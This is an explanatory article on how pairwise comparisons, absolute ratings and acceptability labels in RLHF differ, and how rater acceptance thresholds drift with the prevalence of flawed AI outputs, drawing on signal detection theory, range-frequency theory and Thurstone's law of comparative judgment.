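# Pairwise preference comparisons, missing quality anchors and drifting acceptance thresholds

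## What comparisons, ratings and acceptability labels record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognize one, or at least tell a better answer from a worse one. The people who give these judgments are called raters, or in some papers annotators or labelers.

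Raters work in one of three formats. A pairwise comparison records which of two outputs is better, but not whether either is good enough. An absolute rating scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. An acceptability label puts one output in one of two categories, such as acceptable or flawed. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect similar judgments. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings as supplementary data.

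### One prompt, three judgments

Suppose a user asks a language model who flew on Apollo 11 and when the landing took place. Answer A gives the right date, 20 July 1969, and names three astronauts, but puts Alan Shepard in the seat that belonged to Michael Collins. Answer B names Neil Armstrong alone and dates the landing to 1968. A fairly strict rater might produce these entries:

| Format | What the rater decides | What enters the dataset |
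|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | A over B |
| Absolute rating | How good is each answer, from 1 to 5? | A: 2, B: 1 |
| Acceptability label | Is each answer acceptable? | A: flawed, B: flawed |

The entry "A over B" would look the same if A had been perfect and B had only left out the month, so a developer who has only the comparison cannot tell the two situations apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the winning answer in such data is often not a correct one, since it was only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong. A plain comparison also omits the margin of victory. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists this among the format's drawbacks, along with its susceptibility to the order in which the rater sees the two outputs. Some interfaces do ask for the margin, but "much better" still only describes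 one answer relative to another, which may have been very bad.

A rating records the level of quality, at least in principle. On the sample scale in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 3 means acceptable but nothing special and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful, so the descriptions show roughly where "good enough" begins. The scale is coarse, though, so two answers can get the same score even when raters prefer one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), raters scored two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5 and then compared them. The two formats agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. But when the two helpfulness scores were equal, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases.

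A rating also leaves out the standard the rater used. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) describes how people who score items one at a time tend to rate each one relative to those they have already scored, rather than against an absolute "true" score. If so, a 3 from March and a 3 from June may stand for different levels of quality, and nothing in the data will show the difference.

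The acceptability label records whether an output may go out to a user, which is often the decision a developer has to make. It records almost nothing else. Answers A and B receive the same label, although A needs one name corrected and B needs rewriting. The label also does not show how strict the rater's threshold was. A more lenient rater would pass A because the date and two of the three names are right, so the two raters would label A differently even though they agree on every fact about it.

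Raters can give more than one kind of judgment at once. Wang and colleagues gave their raters an extra choice for pairs in which both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. These were judgments of absolute quality, but Wang and colleagues excluded them from the preference data.

### How judgments become a reward model

Training takes far more scores than people can supply by hand. Developers therefore train a reward model on human or AI judgments to score outputs, then use its scores to train a language model or select among its outputs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state into a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that many later projects copied. At OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked outputs, a reward model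 learned to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher. Another method is rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model to imitate them.

Comparison data contains choices and no scores, so fitting the reward model requires some rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

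P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A's score is 1.5 higher than B's, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the probability is 1 / 1.22, or about 0.82. Under the model, raters should prefer A in about 82 of 100 comparisons.

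Fitting estimates the scores from the choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If A scores 1.5 higher than B and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and the algorithm pushes the two scores closer together.

Scores of 3.5 and 2.0 give the same preference probability, 0.82, as scores of −6.5 and −8.0, because comparisons determine the differences between scores but not the zero point. This is easy to overlook because a trained reward model returns a single number for each answer, which looks like an absolute rating.

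Training on ratings or acceptability labels does not require the Bradley-Terry step. A developer can train a model to predict the rating itself by minimizing squared error, or to predict the probability that an output is correct. The model's scores are meaningful because they use the raters' scale, but they also reflect any shifts in that scale during rating.

### Threshold, sensitivity and prevalence

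Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that models yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, has terms for describing this movement. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how bad it is, which falls somewhere on an internal scale. The threshold, which textbooks call the criterion, is the point on that scale at which the rater starts to judge outputs as flawed. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones, regardless of where the threshold lies. In the simplest version of the theory, it is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound outputs, measured in units of the spread around those averages. Prevalence is the share of flawed outputs among those a rater sees.

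An invented example shows why the first two need separate names. A rater has a d′ of 2, and their impressions follow bell curves of the same width for flawed and sound outputs. With the threshold midway between the two averages, the rater catches 84% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. Those figures become 93% and 31% if the threshold moves down by half a standard deviation, and 69% and 7% if it moves up by the same amount. The rater's ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones is the same in all three cases.

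If prevalence falls from 40% to 10%, as it might when a model improves, a rater with the midway threshold flags 43% of outputs before the improvement and 23% after it. The second figure is too high because most of the flagged outputs are sound, but the drop is large and in the right direction. If the threshold also falls by half a unit, the rater flags 37% after the improvement, a drop of only six points even though three quarters of the flaws are gone. If the threshold instead rises by half a unit, the rater flags 13%, which looks excellent even though nearly a third of the remaining flawed outputs now pass.

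Threshold drift is a change in the acceptance threshold over time while the items and instructions stay the same. Psychologists have observed it in both directions. In some experiments, people widened a category when its members became rare. In others, they missed more targets as targets became rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one of the latter, a blood-cell classification study.

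### Why prevalence changes for people who rate AI outputs

Someone who rates the outputs of a model in training faces a changing defect rate, because training is meant to lower it, whereas a factory inspector may face roughly the same rate for years. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and the model trained on human feedback 21%. A rater who moved from the first model to the second would have seen this flaw about half as often.

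Raters do move between models in this way. Developers prefer judgments on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because feedback on another model's outputs transfers less well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes contracts under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and reports 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. The outputs can change a good deal over such a series while the instructions stay the same.

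The prevalence of failures can also rise. As models become reliable at ordinary requests, developers move human effort to tasks at the edge of what the models can do, where failures are frequent again and often of a kind the rater has not seen before. A training run that goes wrong also makes failures more frequent, with less warning.

Human ratings also depend on how outputs are filtered before people see them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a system at Google DeepMind for checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini model. An AI rater judged every sentence. Its verdict stood when its confidence was above 0.62, and the other 280 sentences went to people. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of those 280, against 87.7% of the full set, so people received a small and unusually hard selection. This kind of filter selects doubtful sentences,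 which aren't necessarily inaccurate, so the share of inaccurate sentences people see could be higher or lower than in the full set. That share will usually change when the developer installs a better AI rater.

AI assistants change the judgment as well as the material. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. With practice, the average accuracy of unassisted raters also rose, from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in a later one. Accuracy depends on both sensitivity and threshold, so neither result shows that a threshold moved. But they show that much else can change in a labeling operation at the same time, which makes a shift in the share of "flawed" labels hard to attribute to any one cause.

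As part of quality control, labeling platforms mix in items with known answers to train and score raters. Epping and colleagues point out that the choice of these items changes the prevalence raters experience, even if the share of positive cases in the real stream is constant. In their field experiment, 20% of the unlabeled images showed the cancerous cells in question. Among the images with known answers, the share was 20% for some raters and 50% for others.

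### Evaluators trained on earlier judgments

A drifting threshold does more damage when judgments are used to train the next evaluator, as many now are. Jain and colleagues note that developers already use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to check them. If a team's threshold was lower in June than in January, an AI rater trained on the June labels will apply that lower threshold to far more outputs than the team could read. The rater may also determine which cases people label next, and their labels then help train its successor. Epping and colleagues warn that a systematic bias in labels can become a systematic bias in the model, and that hiring more raters offers only limited protection when they all see a similar stream of cases and err in the same direction.

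After a few such rounds, a developer who compares this year's flaw rate with last year's cannot tell how much of any difference comes from the quality of the outputs and how much from a change in the standard for calling an output "flawed". Comparisons feed a similar loop through the reward model, and their stability is also unsettled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists among its open questions how repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences.

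The question is which format gives judgments that mean the same thing as the outputs change, and what a developer gives up by choosing it. One view is that acceptability labels drift because a rater's threshold shifts with the outputs they have seen. Another is that comparisons avoid this drift because choosing the better of two outputs needs no threshold. A third is that comparisons cannot replace labels because they have no anchor, a fixed point that gives scores an absolute meaning.

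## The case that acceptability labels drift with what the rater has seen

The evidence for drift comes mostly from laboratory psychology, where researchers can change how often a category appears while holding everything else constant. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues ran seven such experiments with Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In the simplest one, 21 students looked at 1,000 colored dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. The colors ran in small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. The students received no feedback, and there is no exact point where purple ends and blue begins.

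Levari and colleagues compared the answers to the first 200 dots with the answers to the last 200, color by color. The group with a constant share of blue dots answered the same way at the end as at the beginning. The students for whom blue dots had become rare called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Most of the change was in the ambiguous colors in the middle of the range. Levari and colleagues named this tendency to widen a category when its members become rare "prevalence-induced concept change."

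The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. In one experiment, the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and the students' judgments still shifted. In another, they asked two groups to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered one of those groups a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent participants. Both groups shifted, though the bonus helped a little. In Levari and colleagues' regression, students offered the bonus differed from the constant-share group by 15.3 units, compared with 22.0 for students with no special instruction. Students who had the instruction but no bonus differed by 27.8, so asking for consistency did not help by itself.

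A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one. When the share instead rose from 6% to 50%, the students' idea of blue narrowed. If raters of AI outputs behave like this, their idea of a flaw will narrow as a model gets worse and flaws become common.

Dots are very different from chatbot answers, but two of the experiments used richer material. In one, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and they judged more of the ambiguous faces threatening once threatening faces became rare. In the other, 84 students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using other people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In one ambiguous proposal, the experimenter gives participants a plant, describes it as a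 remedy for itching, and records their reaction when it causes itching instead. For one group of students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. By the last 48 proposals, this group rejected ambiguous ones more often than it had at the start, while the group that saw a constant share of unethical proposals did not.

The ethics experiment is the closest of the seven to acceptability labeling. The students read a text, took as long as they liked, and decided whether to approve it. Their behavior would be hard to detect in a labeling operation because each rejection, taken alone, looks like a defensible judgment about a doubtful proposal.

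### When people miss rare targets instead

An older line of research found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Much of this work concerns visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase. Making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise miss rates from around 10% to 30 or 40%. People raise their threshold for reporting a target, and they also stop searching sooner.

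The same change in prevalence had made people more willing to say "blue" and less willing to say "weapon". In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to trial feedback, which is telling people after each judgment whether it was correct. Levari's students had received none, whereas experiments on the low-prevalence effect often provide it.

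To test this, Lyu and colleagues recruited 60 people online, 51 of whom produced usable data. Each person judged 600 dots with trial feedback and 600 without. In both runs, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. Feedback requires a correct answer, so the researchers treated the midpoint of the range as the true boundary of blue. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both cases, so the change was in people's threshold for calling a dot blue.

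A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again produced the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, the category widened, but only among people who did that run first. Those who did it right after the run with feedback kept the strict threshold they had just learned, and their category did not widen. Sensitivity fell in some conditions, for example from 2.51 to 2.26 in one run without feedback, but lower sensitivity makes answers noisier and would not push them all in one direction.

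The two effects are not equally well established. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1 to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40 to 60%. People were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80), which is a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

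Trial feedback increased the shift in threshold by about 0.97. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all the estimates came from a single publication. The shift was also larger when prevalence dropped more.

The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish striking results and small null results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the more likely explanation. They also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Still, overturning an average this large would take a great many unpublished null results, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

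It is less clear how far this finding carries over to AI outputs, because the meta-analysis covers only visual search. In search tasks, leaving out feedback weakens the low-prevalence effect but does not reliably make people widen the category. Rating a chatbot's answer can involve search as well as classification. To notice that an answer about Apollo 11 names Alan Shepard instead of Michael Collins, a rater has to find one wrong name among several right ones, and may stop looking if the last fifty answers had no errors. Deciding whether an answer is too curt is more like deciding whether a dot is blue. Raters use a single "flawed" button for both judgments, which could drift in opposite directions.

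### Skin lesions and blood cells

The widening of categories looks weaker in work that resembles a real labeling job. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used a phone app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Over six days, 803 people made more than 300,000 judgments about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The images came in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of each block, and people received feedback on each trial in some blocks but not in others.

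When the app gave feedback, people had a clearly higher threshold in the 20% blocks and missed more melanomas. Without feedback, the average threshold was 0.34 at high prevalence and 0.31 at low prevalence. The difference is in the direction Levari's results would suggest, but it is tiny and not statistically significant.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found much the same with images of white blood cells, some of which were an abnormal type that is often a sign of leukemia. They tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. The share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20% after 120 images. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal. The paper's regression implies that the threshold rose by about 0.6 standard deviations for novices and by less than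 half of that for professionals, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. Without feedback, the threshold moved from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices who had not yet done the feedback run and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals, and neither change was statistically significant.

These null results deserve some weight, especially Wolfe's, which comes from a very large sample. But both studies changed prevalence less than Levari and colleagues did, going down to 20%, compared with 6% in the dot experiments. They also gave people less time to drift. Wolfe's blocks were 80 images long, and prevalence stayed constant within each one. The blood-cell groups were small, with 13 novices and 9 professionals in the comparisons above. The novices had also practiced with feedback on equal numbers of normal and abnormal cells, which may have kept their judgments stable.

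Another possible explanation is that whether a lesion is a melanoma doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Reviewing earlier experiments, Lyu and colleagues observe that categories widen most reliably when people get no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for what belongs in the category. Judgments about colors and research ethics fit this description. Where a standard exists but is hard to apply, results are mixed. In three experiments, people judged without feedback whether two photographs showed the same person. The category widened in one, widened slightly in another, and did not widen in the third.

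The low-prevalence effect can also appear without any feedback, when researchers tell people that targets are rare or when experts know it from their work. This is slightly at odds with the finding that students widened their idea of blue despite a warning that blue dots would become less common. But the warning didn't specify how rare blue dots would be. A rater who has heard that the new model makes half as many mistakes has more specific information, and might become more inclined to accept doubtful answers.

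Acceptability labels cover this whole spectrum. A careful reader can check whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from its source, so that judgment is close to the melanoma case. Readers have no comparable standard for judging whether an answer is condescending or too cautious, so the dots and the research proposals are the better guide to those labels.

### Why the threshold moves

Lyu and colleagues explain both directions by what people can observe about their own performance. Without feedback, people still have a rough sense of how often they say yes. When targets become rare, they find themselves saying yes less often. They may conclude that they have become too strict and compensate by saying yes to doubtful cases. With feedback, people can see their mistakes, and a change in prevalence alters which mistakes are common. Suppose someone misses 31% of targets and wrongly says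 yes to 31% of non-targets. At 50% prevalence, half of their errors are misses and half are false alarms. At 10% prevalence, nine out of ten errors are false alarms, because non-targets outnumber targets nine to one. The natural response is to say yes less often.

This account fits the carry-over from one block to the next. Wolfe found that a block with feedback shifted people's threshold in the following block, upward if melanomas had been rare and downward if they had been common. The effect had not faded when people returned more than two hours later, or by the second half of the later block. Blocks without feedback had no measurable effect on the next block. Wolfe compares feedback to education, because people seem to have learned how often they ought to say yes.

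Another explanation is a sequential effect, in which the items a rater has just seen and the judgments they gave bias the next judgment. A mildly rude answer may seem ruder after a polite one than after an insulting one. If half of all answers are rude, an ambiguous answer follows a polite one about half the time, so the biases in each direction cancel out. If only 6% are rude, it follows a polite one 94% of the time, and the same small bias pushes nearly every ambiguous answer in the same direction. The shift therefore doesn't require a special reaction to rarity. A model built on such effects accounted for the size of the shift in the experiments with dots, faces and research proposals.

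The third candidate, range-frequency theory, is older than any of these experiments. The psychologist Allen Parducci published it in 1965 to explain how people place things in categories such as "small" or "very large". According to the theory, people judge an item by its position among the other items they have in mind, and position has two components:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance from the lowest item divided by the distance between the lowest and highest items. F is its place in the ranking, which is the share of the other items below it. The weight w sets how much the range counts relative to the ranking.

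Suppose a rater has recently seen nine outputs, with flaws of severity 1 through 9, and gives both components equal weight (w = 0.5). An output of severity 5 is halfway along the range and worse than half of the other outputs, so J is 0.50. The model then improves, and the nine most recent outputs have severities of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 9. The output of severity 5 is still halfway along the range, but it is now worse than seven of the other eight outputs.

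| Severities the rater has in mind | R for severity 5 | F for severity 5 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 17 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.56 |

The rater now judges the severity of the unchanged output to be 0.69, up from 0.50. If the rater calls anything above 0.60 flawed, an output that used to pass now fails.

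The last row suggests a way to test the theory. If the worst output has a severity of 17 instead of 9, the output of severity 5 is only a quarter of the way along the range and its score drops back to 0.56, so a single appalling example makes the middling ones look better. David Levari, the first author of the 2018 experiments, ran a test of this kind in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) that he extended the range of the rare category while its members became rarer, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. The shift became smaller or disappeared. This is good evidence for the theory, because a person who was only trying to keep up their usual number of yes answers would have no obvious reason to stop when the rare items became more extreme.

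*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the shift in color judgments. Range-frequency theory predicted the shift's size and timing, but so did a rival model in which people keep readjusting their threshold, so the experiments do not settle which is right. Albrecht and Spektor note that in some studies of body size, people widened the category for women's bodies but not for men's. A theory based only on the distribution of items cannot explain this difference, which suggests that stereotypes or other prior beliefs also play a part.

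These explanations are compatible, and they all lead to widening when there is no feedback, but they differ on what would make it worse. It could be keeping track of one's rejection rate, if people monitor their own answers, or long runs of good outputs, if the order of items is responsible. Under range-frequency theory, the worst outputs in a batch matter too, so a team that filters out the worst answers before raters see them will make the remaining flaws look more serious.

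### Ratings drift too

Range-frequency theory gives little reason to expect that a five-point scale would solve the problem, even though raters would no longer have to force borderline cases into yes or no. Parducci developed the theory for scales with several categories, and in it a yes-or-no label is a rating with a cutoff applied.

Multiplying J by 4 and adding 1 converts it to a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (terrible). In the example of nine outputs, the rating of the severity 5 output rises from 3.0 to 3.75 after the model improves, while the average rating of all nine falls from 3.0 to about 2.6. If the rater had kept to the original standard, the average would have fallen to 2.25, so the ratings reflect exactly half of the improvement.

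The figure of one half comes from the weight on the range component, which is the only part of the judgment that can reflect an overall improvement. The average of F is always 0.5, because the average output ranks above half of the others however good or bad the batch is. A rater who relied on rank alone would give every batch the same average rating, even if the model had become nearly perfect.

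The same distortion affects labels in a different form. With a cutoff of 0.60, the rater flags four of the nine outputs before the improvement and two after it, although only one would still have failed under the old standard. The output of severity 5 is the only one whose label changes because of the new standard. In the ratings, the mildest and most severe outputs keep their scores, but those in between move up by varying amounts, so a developer cannot correct the ratings by subtracting a constant.

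Unlike labels, ratings preserve the order of the outputs within a single batch, because a more severe flaw always receives a higher J. But neither format keeps a fixed standard from one batch to the next.

These calculations assume that the theory holds for people who rate AI outputs and that a rater's frame of reference consists only of recent outputs. An experienced rater may also remember outputs from years ago that were far worse than anything the current model produces, which would slow the drift. But Wolfe mentions an earlier search experiment in which prevalence changed smoothly over 1,000 trials and people's thresholds appeared to depend on only the last two or three dozen trials. A rater could rate that many short answers in a morning.

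### How drift hides an improvement

The rater in the earlier flag-rate example had a sensitivity of 2, and a lower threshold hid most of the model's improvement. If the rater's sensitivity is 1, which is plausible for subtle flaws, a lower threshold can hide all of the improvement. Suppose a rater with this sensitivity starts with the midway threshold, and the prevalence of flaws falls from 50% to 10%.

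| Flawed outputs | Threshold | Flaws caught | Sound outputs flagged | All outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Midway | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 10% | Midway | 69% | 31% | 35% |
| 10% | Lower by 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 10% | Higher by 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 19% |

Once four fifths of the flaws are gone, the flag rate falls from 50% to 35% if the threshold stays steady. If the threshold drops by half a standard deviation, the flag rate rises to 53%, so the model appears to have become slightly worse. If the threshold rises by the same amount, as in the low-prevalence effect, the flag rate falls to 19%, but half of the remaining flaws go unflagged.

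Drift can also hide a decline in quality. Suppose the prevalence of flaws rises back from 10% to 50%, and the rater's threshold rises by half a standard deviation from the midway point, as Levari's experiment with increasingly common blue dots would suggest. The flag rate then goes from 35% to 33%, even though flaws have become five times as common.

The shift of half a standard deviation is illustrative and may be too large. In the blood-cell study without feedback, the largest shift Lyu and colleagues measured toward leniency about what counts as a target was 0.13, among novices. In this example, a shift of that size would raise the flag rate from 35% to 39%, hiding about a quarter of the recorded improvement. Wolfe's figure of 0.03 would raise it to 36%. The dot experiments suggest a larger shift, but Levari and colleagues could not calculate a threshold in these units because no dot was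 objectively blue. Masking as large as the table shows is therefore possible for vague categories, but less likely where raters can check the answer.

Levari and colleagues saw the same danger for any organization that works to reduce a problem. Its staff judge each new case against surroundings that their own work has improved, so they may not notice that they are succeeding. In AI training, if raters flag half of a much better model's outputs, those labels go into the next round of training, and the model learns to avoid outputs that the same raters would have accepted a few months earlier.

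### A small network that shifted the other way

Since AI systems now do much of the rating, it matters whether they drift as people do. Albrecht and Spektor tested a very simple recurrent neural network, which processes items in sequence and keeps a short memory of earlier ones. It had a single hidden unit and considered five items at a time. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, which the network learned to classify as low or high, with the boundary at 0.5. In the training sequence that imitated the human experiments, the first 500 numbers came evenly from the whole range, and 90% of the later ones came from the lower half.

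On a balanced test, the trained network classified both categories equally well. On a test with few high numbers, it recognized nearly all of the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. When it classified a number as high, it was right 99% of the time. So it had become stricter about the rare category, whereas people without feedback become more generous. Changing the network's size, memory length and training made no real difference to this pattern.

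The network's training helps explain this result. The network received the correct category for every item, which amounts to trial feedback, and people who get trial feedback also become stricter about rare targets. Favoring the common category increases accuracy. For the rater in the previous example, with a sensitivity of 1 and flaws in 10% of outputs, the threshold that produces the fewest errors lies 2.2 standard deviations above the midway point. A rater who used it would be right about 90% of the time but would miss about 96% of the flaws. Albrecht and Spektor note that models trained for accuracy favor the more common category unless their designers correct for it.

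The behavior of a network with one hidden unit is weak evidence of how a large language model would behave as a rater. But an AI rater that learns from labels gathered when flaws were rare could plausibly become biased toward passing outputs. If the people who supplied those labels had meanwhile started counting more things as flaws, the two effects would push the overall flag rate in opposite directions, and it might look stable for reasons unrelated to quality.

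### What this predicts for people who rate AI outputs

Trial feedback requires a known correct answer. Lyu and colleagues remark that in real-world tasks generally, anyone with the information to give perfect feedback would not need a person to do the task. Most outputs are in a rater's queue because nobody knows yet whether they are acceptable. The experiments without feedback are therefore the better model for ordinary labeling, except for the occasional test items with known answers that platforms mix in.

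When a flaw has no clear standard, such as a preachy tone or an unhelpful degree of caution, raters can be expected to broaden what they count as that flaw as the model improves and narrow it as the model gets worse, so the flag rate should change less than the outputs do. For flaws that a rater can verify, the shift should be small or absent. When raters mostly have to search long answers for errors, the miss rate should rise as errors become rarer, particularly if the raters know that the model is good.

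Feedback on test items teaches people how often to say yes, so raters who train on a set with many flawed examples should start work with a low threshold, and those who train on a set with few should start with a high one. Two teams with identical guidelines could then disagree about the same borderline outputs from the first day.

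## The case for comparisons: a judgment that needs no threshold

Two raters with different thresholds will disagree about whether a borderline answer is flawed, but they can still agree that it is worse than another answer. If a change in prevalence mainly moves a rater's threshold, and choosing between two outputs does not involve that threshold, the rater's choice between the same two outputs should stay the same as a model improves or gets worse.

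### Thurstone's law

The theory behind this argument is almost a century old. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that no physical instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. When people compare two specimens, they get an impression of each and report the one that seems better. If the specimens are close in quality, their impressions often swap places. If they are far apart, this rarely happens. The share of times that one specimen beats the other therefore shows how far apart they are:

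S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations in those impressions. The term x₁₂ is the share of wins converted into a distance on the bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.71 for 76% and 1.41 for 92%.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both spreads equal 1 and the impressions fluctuate independently, so the square root becomes √2. Thurstone thought this version suitable for "rather coarse scaling". The closely related Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function instead of the bell curve. There, a score difference of 1.15 also gives a 76% chance of winning.

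The law lets researchers check whether a set of comparisons is consistent. If A beats B in 76% of comparisons and B beats C in 76%, Case V places A one unit above B and B one unit above C. A is then two units above C and should beat it in 92% of comparisons. If A wins much less often than that, a single scale of quality does not describe the judgments well. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" and counted these consistency checks among the law's main attractions.

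### Why the threshold cancels

Suppose a rater's impressions of badness have a spread of 1 for both flawed and sound outputs, and the two averages are d′ apart. The rater sees one flawed output, which makes an impression F, and one sound output, which makes an impression S. To label them, the rater checks whether each impression is above the threshold c. To compare them, the rater only has to decide which impression is larger. Even a rater who thinks of each output as "this far above or below my threshold" ends up with the same answer, because the threshold drops out of the difference:

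(F − c) − (S − c) = F − S

The rater chooses correctly when the difference F − S is greater than zero. This difference is d′ on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up (1 + 1 = 2). The share of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a d′ of 1, this is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

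| Threshold, relative to the midway point | Flawed outputs caught by labels | Sound outputs flagged by labels | Correct choices in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The last column matters for drift because it is constant. It does not prove that people are more perceptive when they compare. With the midway threshold, a rater who labels single outputs is right 69% of the time, and the comparison does better partly because the rater sees two outputs, one of which is certain to be worse.

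UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a teaching page on the psychology of perception, explains that most vision researchers have given up yes-or-no tasks because the answers depend on the observer's threshold for saying yes. Instead, they show an observer two stimuli, only one of which contains the signal, and ask which one it was. This choice requires no threshold, so the researchers can use the percentage of correct answers directly as a measure of sensitivity.

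A comparison can also stay the same when judgments change in more complicated ways than a constant shift. In the earlier range-frequency example, improving the model raised the judged severity of one output from 0.50 to 0.69. It would have raised that of an output of severity 4 from 0.38 to 0.56. The two judgments rise by different amounts, but the more severe output still looks worse. Any change that preserves the order of impressions leaves the comparison unchanged, provided the rater judges both outputs in the same frame of mind.

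A shared frame of mind can improve comparisons. Thurstone noted that someone in a generous mood will see a little more excellence in both handwriting specimens, which makes the correlation r between the two impressions positive. If half of the variance in a rater's impressions comes from mood, and the mood is the same for both outputs, then r is 0.5, the spread of the difference falls from 1.41 to 1, and the share of correct choices rises from 0.76 to 0.84. Contrast between the specimens lowers r, because an unusually fine one can make its neighbor look worse. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting, though he had not yet tested it.

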